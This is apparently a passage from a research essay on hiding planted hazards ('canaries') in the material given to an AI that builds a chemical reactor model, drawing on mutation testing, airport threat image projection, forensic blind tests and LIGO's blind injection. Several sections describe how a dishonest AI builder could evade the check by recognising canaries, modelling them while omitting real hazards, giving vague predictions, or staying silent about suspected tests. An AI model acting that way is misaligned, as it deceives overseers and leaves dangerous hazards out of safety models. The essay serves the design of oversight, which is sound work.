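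Mutation testing relies on two hypotheses to justify the assumption that tests which detect tiny planted changes will also detect real mistakes, many of which look quite different. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that good programmers write nearly correct programs, so a single small change is a reasonable model of a realistic bug. The coupling hypothesis, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward put forward in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), holds that tests sensitive enough to detect simple errors will also detect most complex ones. For example, a test that detects a "greater than" sign in place of "greater than or equal to" has to try a value right at the boundary, so it has a good chance of exposing a more complicated mistake there. Because the coupling hypothesis is a claim about how programs tend to fail, only experiments can establish how often it is true.

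Mutation changes a finished program to check its tests, whereas a canary changes the material to be modelled to check the builder. An overseer could use both. Once the builder delivers a reactor model, the overseer could delete the main reaction from a copy and see whether the acceptance test rejects it. Aguilar Martín's faulty function for the game Beacon was much like a mutant, and it passed a test of 2,000 random games. Deleting known hazards takes little effort and can show that an acceptance test is too weak. But the overseer can only delete hazards that the builder included, so a test that catches these deletions gives no direct evidence about hazards the builder left out.

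### Comparing mutants with real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether mutants can replace real faults in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* There was little evidence at the time, and they knew of only three earlier studies that compared the two. In 2005, Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants were a good substitute for real faults and that faults planted by hand were not, but all 38 of their real faults came from one program of about 6,000 lines. Namin and Kakarla repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults in that program.

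The result for hand-planted faults is a warning to overseers, despite the small sample. A person who writes a canary will probably try to make it realistic, but may misjudge what a realistic hazard looks like to a builder.

Just and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines of code, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, 357 were faults that the researchers could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. They also generated 230,000 mutants of the corrected code.

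For each fault, they compared two sets of tests that were identical except for one extra test that exposed the fault. If the extra test also detected mutants the others had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. A programmer trying to improve the mutation score would then have had a reason to write such a test. By this standard, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant.

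Part of that figure reflects code coverage, because a test that runs new code will usually detect some mutants there, whatever the real fault is. Of the 222 extra tests that increased coverage, 94% detected new mutants, compared with 59% of the 258 that didn't. The tests that increased coverage detected an average of 28 new mutants each, and the others detected two. When the tests already run the faulty code, the link between mutants and a real fault is much weaker than the overall figure suggests.

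The other 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues examined each one and concluded that stronger or additional rules for making mutants could cover 32 of them. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of those cases, the programmer had used an incorrect algorithm. In another, a program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the result was zero. If the product of two large whole numbers is too big to store, the stored result can be zero even though neither number is. Finding that mistake requires thinking about how computers store large numbers, and a test can detect ordinary mutants without using such numbers.

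Leaving the decomposition out of a reactor model is probably closer to using the wrong algorithm than to flipping a sign. The builder misunderstands what happens in the reactor, and the model can still be internally consistent. Encouragingly, mutants made by deleting a statement were among those most often coupled to real faults, so simple deletions can evidently stand in for some real mistakes. An overseer would still need several kinds of canary, including some that require the builder to recognise a whole mechanism.

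Just and colleagues then asked whether test sets with higher mutation scores are also better at finding real faults. Using 35,141 automatically generated test sets, they compared those that caught a given real fault with those that missed it. For 182 of the 194 usable faults, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only code that both sets ran. In each of the five programs, a set that caught the fault had, on average, a 66% to 81% chance of scoring higher than one that missed it, compared with 50% for guessing. Mutation scores also predicted whether a set would catch a fault better than code coverage did in four of the five programs.

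This is good evidence that mutation scores contain useful information, but two things may have inflated the correlation. The researchers controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests, and a larger test set often detects more mutants and more real faults simply because it covers more cases. The tools also differed greatly in quality. One only tried to make programs crash, and it exposed just two of the real faults. Test sets from weak tools tend to do badly on both measures, which makes the measures look more closely related.

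The sample contains only faults that someone had found, reported and fixed, and that a test could reproduce. The hardest faults are the least likely to meet those conditions. Any check of canaries against real hazards has the same limit, because the overseer can compare them only with hazards people already know about.

### Faults written by language models

Fixed rules often produce mutants that look artificial, but a language model can instead write a fault to fit a description. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for a chosen kind of fault, such as a failure to protect users' privacy. A language model inserts such faults into existing code, and the system looks for those that the current tests miss. The language model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

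Meta applied the system to 10,795 classes, or units of code, from its Android apps. The system produced 9,095 faults and 571 new tests. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed tests from the system, accepted 73% and judged 36% relevant to privacy. These figures suggest that the tests were useful, but they do not measure whether the faults were realistic. An engineer might accept a test because it covers a neglected part of the program, even if no programmer would make the mistake that prompted it.

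An overseer could create canaries this way by asking a trusted language model for dozens of plausible hazards in a particular reactor, spreading the evidence for each through the documents, and having a chemist check the results. This would be much faster than inventing each hazard by hand. But the builder may easily find hazards that another language model easily thought of, especially if the two had similar training. The canaries would then be easier to find than real hazards, and Mills's formula would underestimate the number of real hazards missing from the world model.

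Methods researchers used on older kinds of planted error could help here. An overseer could collect real hazards that engineers discovered late at other plants, and give an honest builder documents from before the discovery. Comparing the builder's miss rates for these hazards and for the generated canaries would show whether the two are about equally hard to find. The builder would have to be unfamiliar with the real hazards, which is difficult to arrange because language models have read so much of the published record.

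### When the builder is an adversary

In all the software studies, people were trying to find the errors, either themselves or with tools. Native errors might be harder to find than planted ones, but nobody made them harder to find in response to the test. A dishonest builder, however, can partly control the difference between the rates at which planted and native errors are found.

Suppose a plant has 60 real hazards and the overseer adds 50 canaries. The builder recognises all the canaries and models them correctly, but includes only 24 of the real hazards. Mills's formula gives 24 × 50/50 = 24 real hazards in total, which implies that none are missing, although 36 are. An honest builder that found 40 canaries and the same 24 real hazards would get an estimate of 30, so it would appear to have missed six hazards, while the dishonest builder appears to have missed none because it modelled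 every canary.

Mills's method therefore requires canaries and real hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that the builder can't observe any difference between them. With ordinary testers, keeping the planted errors secret largely meets this requirement, because testers can't use a difference they don't notice. An AI builder, however, may be able to recognise a canary from its style or from small inconsistencies in the documents.

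The builder also doesn't need to recognise canaries if it has a reason to omit one particular hazard. If it wants approval for a controller that runs the reactor hot, it can leave out the decomposition and model every canary honestly. To test for this, the overseer needs canaries that would also block something the builder wants, which requires a good guess about what that is.

A high mutation score is weaker evidence when the builder is an adversary, for a similar reason. Just and colleagues found that 27% of real faults were not coupled to any mutant, and those faults arose by accident. A builder that knew how the overseer's acceptance test worked could look every time for an omission that was not coupled to any mutant.

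## Planted threat images in airport baggage screening

Airports have been planting known hazards during real baggage screening for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It then records whether the screener, the security officer checking the image, reports the threat. Screeners know that the system monitors them, but not which images it will alter. Screeners' results show how many planted threats are needed to score a screener reliably, and how scores change when the planted threats look odd or become familiar.

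The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to at least 1964, when the psychologist Broadbent discussed it for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

### How projection works

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual system. For between 1% and 4% of bags, the software picks a threat from a library of recorded images and projects it at a random position onto the image of the bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If the threat was not fictional, staff inspect the bag further. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger) adds that a screener who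 doesn't respond in time sees a message about the missed image.

The score is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener reports. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold must have more training, and the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar policy. Airports also use projection to keep screeners alert and give them feedback, because real threats are rare. But the feedback can teach screeners what planted threats look like as well as what weapons look like. An overseer who only wants to test a builder does not need to give it this feedback.

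### How many planted threats a score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. To estimate it, they split each screener's planted images into two groups and checked how well the two hit rates agreed. A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough for a first indication, but decisions about individuals require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

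| Reliability | Insertions per screener, first half-year | Insertions per screener, last half-year | Average over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

If a score has reliability r, a score from k times as many insertions has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many insertions. The average screener saw 345 insertions in half a year, and in the last half-year nobody saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9. The number needed had doubled because hit rates had risen. When most screeners find more than nine threats in ten, their scores are too close together to distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

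An overseer with one builder wants to know what share of hazards that builder captures, which reliability doesn't measure because it describes how well a score ranks people. If the builder captures eight of ten canaries, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. But hiding 100 canaries in the documents for one reactor would change them so much that they described a different reactor. An overseer could plant a few in each of many projects and pool the results, provided the same AI model writes all the world models and behaves the same way across projects.

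The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. Screeners whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had just under 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. The larger result is evidence that performance on planted images predicts performance on real objects.

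However, screeners detected a higher share of projected threats than of threats in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of projected threats probably won't detect 90% of real ones. Canary scores may likewise be better for comparing honest builders than for estimating how many hazards a world model lacks.

### Odd pictures and easy bags

Some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained an artefact, usually a threat that seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. They thought 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun in plain view. About a third of the images had at least one of these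 problems. The share was 65% for threats projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into a bag.

These ratings don't show how often screeners rely on artefacts at work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the threats. Screeners found threats at an odd angle more often, by about 6.5 percentage points. Threats that passed through another object were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to find the threat before noticing the problem. Since only about one image in six had an odd angle, removing this artefact would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

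The choice of bag made a much larger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out bags with simple contents, the detection rate fell by about ten points. The software often projects threats into simple bags, whereas a real attacker would probably choose a more complicated bag. A canary can also be realistic but too easy to find, for example if the cleaning agent has its own page instead of a line in a table of 200 chemicals.

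### How reuse weakens the test

The study by Buser and colleagues used two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing roughly 250 threats from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. At that minimum rate, about two-thirds of the original images would remain after four years. Over those four years, a screener who saw the average number of insertions would see about 2,760, or five to six per threat in the two libraries.

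Screeners therefore had many chances to learn the pictures. Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from familiarity rather than better screening. Suppose a screener finds 80% of unfamiliar threats and every threat they remember. Once they remember half the library, their hit rate is 90%, although they are no better at finding a weapon they have never seen.

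Replacing images helps, but it makes trends harder to interpret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from the US Congress's audit office, explains that the TSA might replace an image that most screeners find with a harder one, and reassess an image that they often miss. The average detection rate could then fall because the images got harder, even if screeners were just as skilled as before. The TSA also made these choices with incomplete data, since nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results in 2013. A better check on familiarity is to mix new images with old ones and compare the hit rates, as long as the two groups are otherwise about equally difficult.

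The same check would work for canaries. Unlike a screener, who remembers pictures from earlier shifts, a language model may start each project with no memory of the last one, so an overseer could give it the same canary twice without making the canary familiar. But if the canary gets into a new model's training data, for example through a published report or the records of earlier projects, every copy of that model may recognise it. The safest policy is to retire a canary once its details leave the overseer's control.

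About 600 of the 1,000 images in each library showed bombs, and most of the rest showed guns and knives. Even when the pictures are new, a high score on them is weak evidence that a screener would spot a kind of weapon nobody has thought to photograph. In 2015 the TSA set up a team whose tasks included updating the library for emerging threats, but a threat has to become known before anyone can add it. Canaries based on past accidents have the same limit.

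### Why planting threats changes the search

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one or two images in a hundred did. According to Cox's 2026 conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

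Some psychologists suspected that the misses were mostly slips by people used to pressing "no". In their experiment, the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. But later studies found it persists when the search is reasonably hard, as it is for guns and knives. It also appears in newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which screeners checked five sets of bags. They found threats more reliably in the fourth set, which contained many more of them, and part of the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

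The effect can be much larger for very rare items. Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a baggage-screening game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since players had less practice with the rarest items.

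Planting threats is partly a remedy for this effect, so it changes the behaviour the score measures. At the European airport, the software altered the images of 2.9% of bags, or about one in 34. If screeners can't tell planted threats from real ones, they search as though threats were fairly common, and their detection of real threats should improve too. The score then measures their performance with projection on, which is how the airport operates. But if they can tell the difference, real threats still seem extremely rare to them. CREST, a British security research centre, warns in a guide that projected images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common.

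The improvement may also be limited to the kinds of threat that the airport plants. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, an experiment with targets of a particular colour or orientation, volunteers missed more of whichever kind was rarer. Frequent practice with guns might therefore do little to help screeners spot unfamiliar bombs. Extra vigilance can also produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, and the only one that worked, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, had this effect.

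Canaries could change a builder's work in a similar way, though for a different reason. After reading about 20 strange chemical reactions, a builder might search the documents more carefully for others, or concentrate on chemistry and neglect the pumps. An overseer could check for this by giving a trusted builder the same documents with and without canaries, then comparing how many known real hazards it includes each time. If it includes more when canaries are present, its score will overstate how well it does on projects without them.

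### Covert tests and the 2015 failures

A covert test uses a physical object, so the X-ray image contains no projection artefacts. It can also test bag searches and pat-downs, which projection leaves out. But staff may recognise the person carrying the object. According to GAO, the TSA ran about 6,500 covert tests a year with local role players. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed secret, because airports had trouble finding role players whom the screeners wouldn't know. An overseer could similarly give away a realistic canary by delivering it in a file that the builder never normally receives.

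The best-known result from covert testing comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security. Citing officials briefed on the results, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that undercover teams got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of about 96%. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that government officials confirmed the results to CNN. The figure is therefore well supported, though it comes from officials speaking to journalists.

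In 2017 the inspector general completed another round of undercover tests. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* says that the report was classified and that a source told ABC News the failure rate was around 80%. Comparing this with the earlier rate doesn't establish that screening improved, because the tests may have differed in difficulty. No later official failure rate seems to be public. HSToday, covering a subsequent GAO review, reports that the TSA identified 62 potential risks between May 2015 and June 2019, but that count doesn't measure how often screening fails.

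The 96% failure rate and the 88% hit rate for projected threats that Riz à Porta and colleagues recorded come from different countries and measure different things. A projection score covers one person's reading of an X-ray image, while the inspector general's teams were trying to get past the whole checkpoint. 50SkyShades' *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing* reports that John Roth, the inspector general, attributed failures to technology and procedures as well as human error. Some of the 67 failures may not have involved a screener misreading an image, so the gap between the two rates does not show that projection scores are worthless.

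Detection also depends on how difficult a test the testers choose. The airport's quality control team rated the difficulty of covert tests, and Buser and colleagues included three difficulty levels in their statistical model, plus a category for tests of unknown difficulty. For a gun and a screener with an average projection score, the model implies a detection rate of about 82% at the lowest level, 61% at the middle level and 35% at the highest. An overseer who chooses the canaries has similar control over the result, which is another reason to try them on a trusted builder first.

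An overseer could also run the equivalent of a covert test. Besides checking whether the reactor model includes the cleaning agent's reaction, they could submit a controller that would trigger the reaction and see whether the verifier rejects it. This would catch failures that inspecting the model misses, such as a safety specification that ignores a correctly modelled reaction.

### Differences between a screener and an AI builder

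Much of the screening research concerns human attention. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time so that their performance doesn't decline. Roth (2015) told the US Senate that screeners spend long hours on tedious tasks that require constant vigilance. A language model doesn't get bored in this sense, so an overseer shouldn't use the prevalence effect to predict how many hazards it will miss. It can still miss rare rules for other reasons, as one did in Aguilar Martín's chess variant, where its instructions left out the tiebreak.

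A screener also has no reason to report planted guns and let real ones through. If a gun looks artificial, the screener reports it, and the only harm is a slightly inflated score. The one-point effect that Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated for artefacts therefore applies to people who want to find every threat. A dishonest builder could use the same clues to decide which hazards it can leave out without being caught, and the screening studies don't estimate how much damage that would do.

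## Blind samples in forensic laboratories and gravitational-wave searches

Airport screeners learn within seconds whether a threat was fictional, but some forensic laboratories and physicists have kept their planted tests secret for much longer. One laboratory also pays its staff to report cases they suspect are tests, and their reports give an idea of how often people can recognize a planted case.

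### Declared and blind tests

A proficiency test gives an analyst a sample with a known answer. The analyst knows that a declared test is a test, whereas a blind test sends an invented case through the normal workflow and the analyst is meant to think it is real. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that it had started blind testing that September. Its accreditation already required an annual test, but analysts in nearly every forensic laboratory in the United States knew when they were taking one.

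Declared tests often arrive with unusual packaging, paperwork and case numbers. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, warn that these differences may inflate accuracy. They cite a 1977 comparison by LaMotte and colleagues, in which laboratories made more false positives and false negatives on blind samples than on declared ones. Blind tests come closer to showing how analysts normally perform, because the analysts don't know they are being checked.

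### How Houston invents a case

The Houston centre works mainly for the city's police department but is independent of it. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to senior management, runs the blind tests. For each test, staff reserve a real police case number, generate a false name and date of birth, choose a Houston address from an online map, and invent an offence to suit the evidence.

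For a drink-driving case, the managers buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in the kit that police officers use. For fingerprint cases, volunteers enter their prints in the local database under false names, then handle objects such as tools and drink cans. The police supply drugs and guns that were due for destruction. In the firearms section, the managers make the evidence themselves because the work requires expertise.

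The evidence then goes to the police property room for a barcode and comes back to the laboratory by the usual route. The request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to take part. The Quality Division tells the officer about the case, since an officer who didn't recognise it could reveal the test if an analyst called with a question.

The Houston Forensic Science Center aims for blind tests to equal about 5% of each section's completed casework. Its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, records 350 blind tests in 2024 and 4,078 over the programme's first ten years. Staff spent roughly 5,000 hours creating the evidence, or a little over an hour per case. A canary would probably take longer, because the overseer would also have to establish how the planted hazard behaves.

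### How often analysts recognised the tests

Hundl and colleagues published counts for the period from September 2015 to December 2018.

| Discipline | Submitted | Completed | Recognised | Recognised, as a share of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 396 | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 291 | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 120 | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 44 | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
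| Firearms | 26 | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Firearms, blind second opinions | 41 | 40 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Forensic biology | 36 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital forensics | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Audio and video | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 973 | 901 | 51 | 5.7% |

The overall rate is slightly too low because it includes 40 blind second opinions, in which an examiner rechecks evidence without seeing the first examiner's conclusions but knows about the exercise. Without those cases, analysts recognised 51 of 861 tests, or 5.9%. The smaller sections give little information on their own. The firearms result is compatible with a true recognition rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and the rate in forensic biology could be as high as 17% even though analysts recognised none of the 16 tests.

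Many of the cues that a sample was a blind test had nothing to do with forensic science. Toxicology analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived in one batch. Two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample and saw that their results were almost identical. One fingerprint examiner found the Quality Division listed in the record of who had held the item.

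Other cues came from the evidence itself. Drugs bought from a vendor didn't look like Houston's street drugs, fired bullets looked "too clean", and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The Quality Division used these discoveries to improve later tests. Its staff began filling in forms with their non-dominant hands, and the firearms managers once fired a gun into a cow's liver to get a less perfect bullet.

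An overseer could make similar mistakes with a canary. The documents about the cleaning agent might be tidier than the rest, share a creation date, or carry the name of someone who never works on the plant.

### Why false suspicions matter

Houston analysts who correctly report that a sample is a blind test receive a Starbucks gift card and explain what gave the test away, while those who are wrong pay a dollar. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, values the card at $10 and reports that over about four years the laboratory's director gave out about a dozen cards and collected "a couple dollars". A dozen cards is hard to reconcile with 51 recognised tests, though one card may have covered several cases from the same batch.

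The dollars are useful because an overseer who logs only correct suspicions can't know whether analysts can tell tests from real cases. Suppose an analyst handles 1,000 cases, including 50 blind tests, and correctly suspects 25 of the tests. If the analyst also suspects 475 of the 950 real cases, they are suspecting half of everything and can't tell the two apart. If they suspect only ten real cases, they recognise tests quite well.

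One firearms examiner correctly identified a case as a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although according to Hundl and colleagues she had never examined that gun. She may have been lucky or noticed something she couldn't put into words. A record of how often she mistook real cases for tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

A dozen cards and two dollars would mean that about six in seven reports were correct, even though only about one case in 20 was a test, so the analysts were clearly doing much better than guessing. But they probably also had suspicions they didn't report. With a $10 prize and a $1 penalty, it pays to report any case with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being a test, and analysts who did so would probably have made many more false reports. They seem to have reported only when they felt fairly sure, so 5.9% likely underestimates how often a test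 looked suspicious.

Having analysts rate every case from 0 (certainly real) to 100 (certainly a test) would be more informative. The overseer could then calculate how often a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real case. If this happens 50% of the time, the ratings contain no information about which cases are tests.

Ratings would also show when analysts are certain that a case is real, which reports of suspected tests don't show. Houston's blind fingerprint cases involve only property and other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory would have to run prints from more serious cases through state or federal databases. An examiner who noticed this would know that a fingerprint from a murder scene is never a test.

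That knowledge would help a cheat far more than recognising 6% of the tests, which in the example with 1,000 cases means three of the 50. An analyst who recognised those three and then faked 50 of the other 997 results at random would have about an 8% chance of avoiding every test, compared with 7% if they had recognised none. But an examiner who knew that murder cases were never tests could fake all of those without risk. Likewise, if an overseer only plants chemical reactions, a builder that knows this can safely leave out a pump failure.

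### Mistakes by the testers

Hundl and colleagues judged all 901 completed tests satisfactory. The results that surprised the Quality Division were caused by how it had prepared the samples. In one case, an analyst correctly reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, because the Quality Division had contaminated it. In another, the analyst found no PCP on a cigarette dipped in the drug, probably because too little remained to detect. An overseer who finds a canary missing should likewise check the planted evidence before blaming the builder.

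An analyst can get a satisfactory result on a blind test without finding the answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analyses 51 blind cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called the result inconclusive in 225 (43%) of the 529 comparisons where the correct answer was that the items did or didn't match. The rate was 31% for items from the same gun and 74% for items from different guns.

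The laboratory accepts an inconclusive result if the evidence is too poor to justify a firmer one. That is reasonable, especially since the laboratory deliberately made many of the firearms tests difficult, but it makes a perfect record less impressive. A builder could exploit a similar rule by writing that cleaning agents "may react with process chemicals" without giving a temperature or a rate. The statement is true, but a verifier couldn't use it to reject a dangerous controller. The overseer should decide in advance how specific a prediction must be to count as capturing the canary.

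Blind samples can also end up in real records, just as a canary would stay in the finished model if the overseer forgot to remove it. The Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from blind tests to CODIS, the national DNA database, according to minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025).

### The false gravitational wave of 2010

Physicists kept a planted signal secret from a much larger group for six months. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, and Virgo, an observatory in Italy, look for them by measuring minute changes in the lengths of their long detector arms. In 2010 nobody had yet detected a wave directly. The researchers had agreed to let a few colleagues secretly inject false signals and record them in a sealed envelope. These colleagues might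 inject none, so the others could not assume that a promising signal was false.

On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, a graduate student on call that night recalls his phone waking him at 2:40 a.m. LIGO reports in its account of the exercise that the scientists on duty immediately recognised the pattern of a merger. They knew it could be an injection but also knew to treat it as real.

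The researchers alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky the signal seemed to come from. The researchers calculated that random noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and they looked for faults in the instruments. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and an independent committee checked the work. The vote to announce it was unanimous. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people and another 100 on a video link, the researchers opened the envelope and learned that the signal was an injection.

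Some of the researchers' conclusions didn't match the contents of the envelope. They had identified two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the planted signal represented a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. The injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error at one detector. Once the researchers allowed for both mistakes, their analysis gave the right answers. As in Houston, the testers had made the error, and after a less careful comparison they would have blamed the people they were testing.

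The signal was convincing partly because it was injected by physically moving the detectors' mirrors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) calls this a hardware injection, as distinct from a software injection, which adds a signal to the recorded data. LIGO's early detectors moved the mirrors using magnets attached to them. The control system then responds much as it would to a real wave, and the signal passes through the sensors, the calibration and the analysis.

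A software injection skips the instrument, so it can't reveal a fault there. It might also be easier to recognise, because a suspicious researcher could compare the final data with an earlier recording and find the signal missing from the earlier one. Moving the mirrors instead puts the signal in both. An actuator pushes on the mirrors, which a real wave does not, but Biwer and colleagues explain that the detector's response differs only at high frequencies and in ways they understand well.

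An overseer should therefore introduce a canary where evidence of a real hazard would begin. If the overseer just adds a paragraph about the cleaning agent to a safety manual, the purchase records and temperature logs won't match it. It would be more convincing to use the agent in a small pilot plant and let the ordinary instruments record the reaction. This would be expensive, but it would also test whether the plant's records contain enough information for an honest builder to find the hazard.

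### Mistaking a real event for a plant

LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave on 14 September 2015. Nobody made any blind injections during that observing run, according to Biwer and colleagues, yet some researchers reportedly mistook the signal for one at first. According to a talk from LIGO (2017), a scientist who sees a promising event can stay up all night working on what might be a Nobel prize, or may be tempted to decide that "it's probably a blind injection" and get some sleep. The talk also describes a benefit of injections, which give people who are eager to believe in a discovery a reason to doubt it.

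This doubt can be rational. If researchers expect one planted signal per run but only one real signal every ten runs, a convincing signal is ten times more likely to be a plant than a real event. If they expect ten real signals per run, the odds are reversed. Planting is therefore most likely to make people dismiss real events when real events are rare, which is also when practice is most valuable. LIGO had no plans for further blind injections when Biwer and colleagues wrote in 2016. That makes sense for an observatory that had begun to find real signals, although LIGO may have had other reasons.

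In 2010, LIGO and Virgo reduced the risk of dismissing a real signal as a test by agreeing to investigate every candidate as if it were real. An overseer needs a similar rule. An engineer who knows that the overseer uses strange, invented reactions as canaries might see a real decomposition reaction in a reactor model, assume it is a canary and delete it. To prevent this, the overseer should keep an exact, sealed list of canaries and have someone check it before anyone removes a hazard. A well-meaning builder could make the same mistake earlier by leaving out a real hazard because it looks like a test that doesn't belong in the finished model.

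### People who had no reason to cheat

Like the airport screeners, Houston's analysts and the gravitational-wave researchers wanted to do well and had no reason to treat plants differently. Houston's recognition rate therefore describes people who noticed tests while working honestly and had a small incentive to say so, and the laboratory's lack of errors doesn't show that blind tests catch cheats.

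Annie Dookhan, a forensic chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory, reported results for drug samples she had never tested and added drugs to samples that had tested negative. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that a programme like Houston's would do much to deter or expose chemists who cheat. This is plausible if they can't recognise the tests and can't easily guess the answers. If nine in ten suspicious powders contain the drug that the police expect, a chemist who fakes ten blind tests by reporting that drug has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. Including more tests with unexpected answers would greatly reduce that chance.

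A chemist who could recognise the test samples could pass by analysing only those properly, and would have good reason to forgo the gift card and say nothing. An overseer can ask a builder to flag suspected canaries, but if a dishonest builder flags none, that is little evidence that the canaries are well hidden.

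## A worked example with planted hazards in a chemical plant model

The reactor from the earlier sections makes a good worked example because chemists can measure many of its hazards and investigators have documented similar accidents in detail. The plant is hypothetical, and so are its numbers, except for those attributed to a named source. A new search of preprints posted since June 2025 still found no trial of the scheme, only related work such as Yu's survey of world-model safety, though the search could easily have missed one.

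In the example, an AI has to write a world model of a batch reactor, which makes its product in separate runs. As before, a normal batch runs at 80 °C and the product starts to decompose above about 140 °C. The model must predict temperature and pressure for any setting of the heater, the valves and the feed. The AI receives 300 documents, sensor logs from 900 batches, and a simulator that it can run but whose code it can't read. The overseer wants to hide 20 canaries in this material.

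### Where the canaries could come from

The overseer has three main sources, and each has a different weakness.

| Source | Realism | Certainty about the true behaviour | Risk that the builder already knows the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dynamics in the simulator | Lowest | Complete, because the overseer wrote the equation | Low |
| Real hazards that the logs reveal but the documents don't name | Highest | High, after laboratory tests | Often high |
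| Unpublished incidents | High | Mixed, because investigators may not settle the cause | Low at first, but it can rise |

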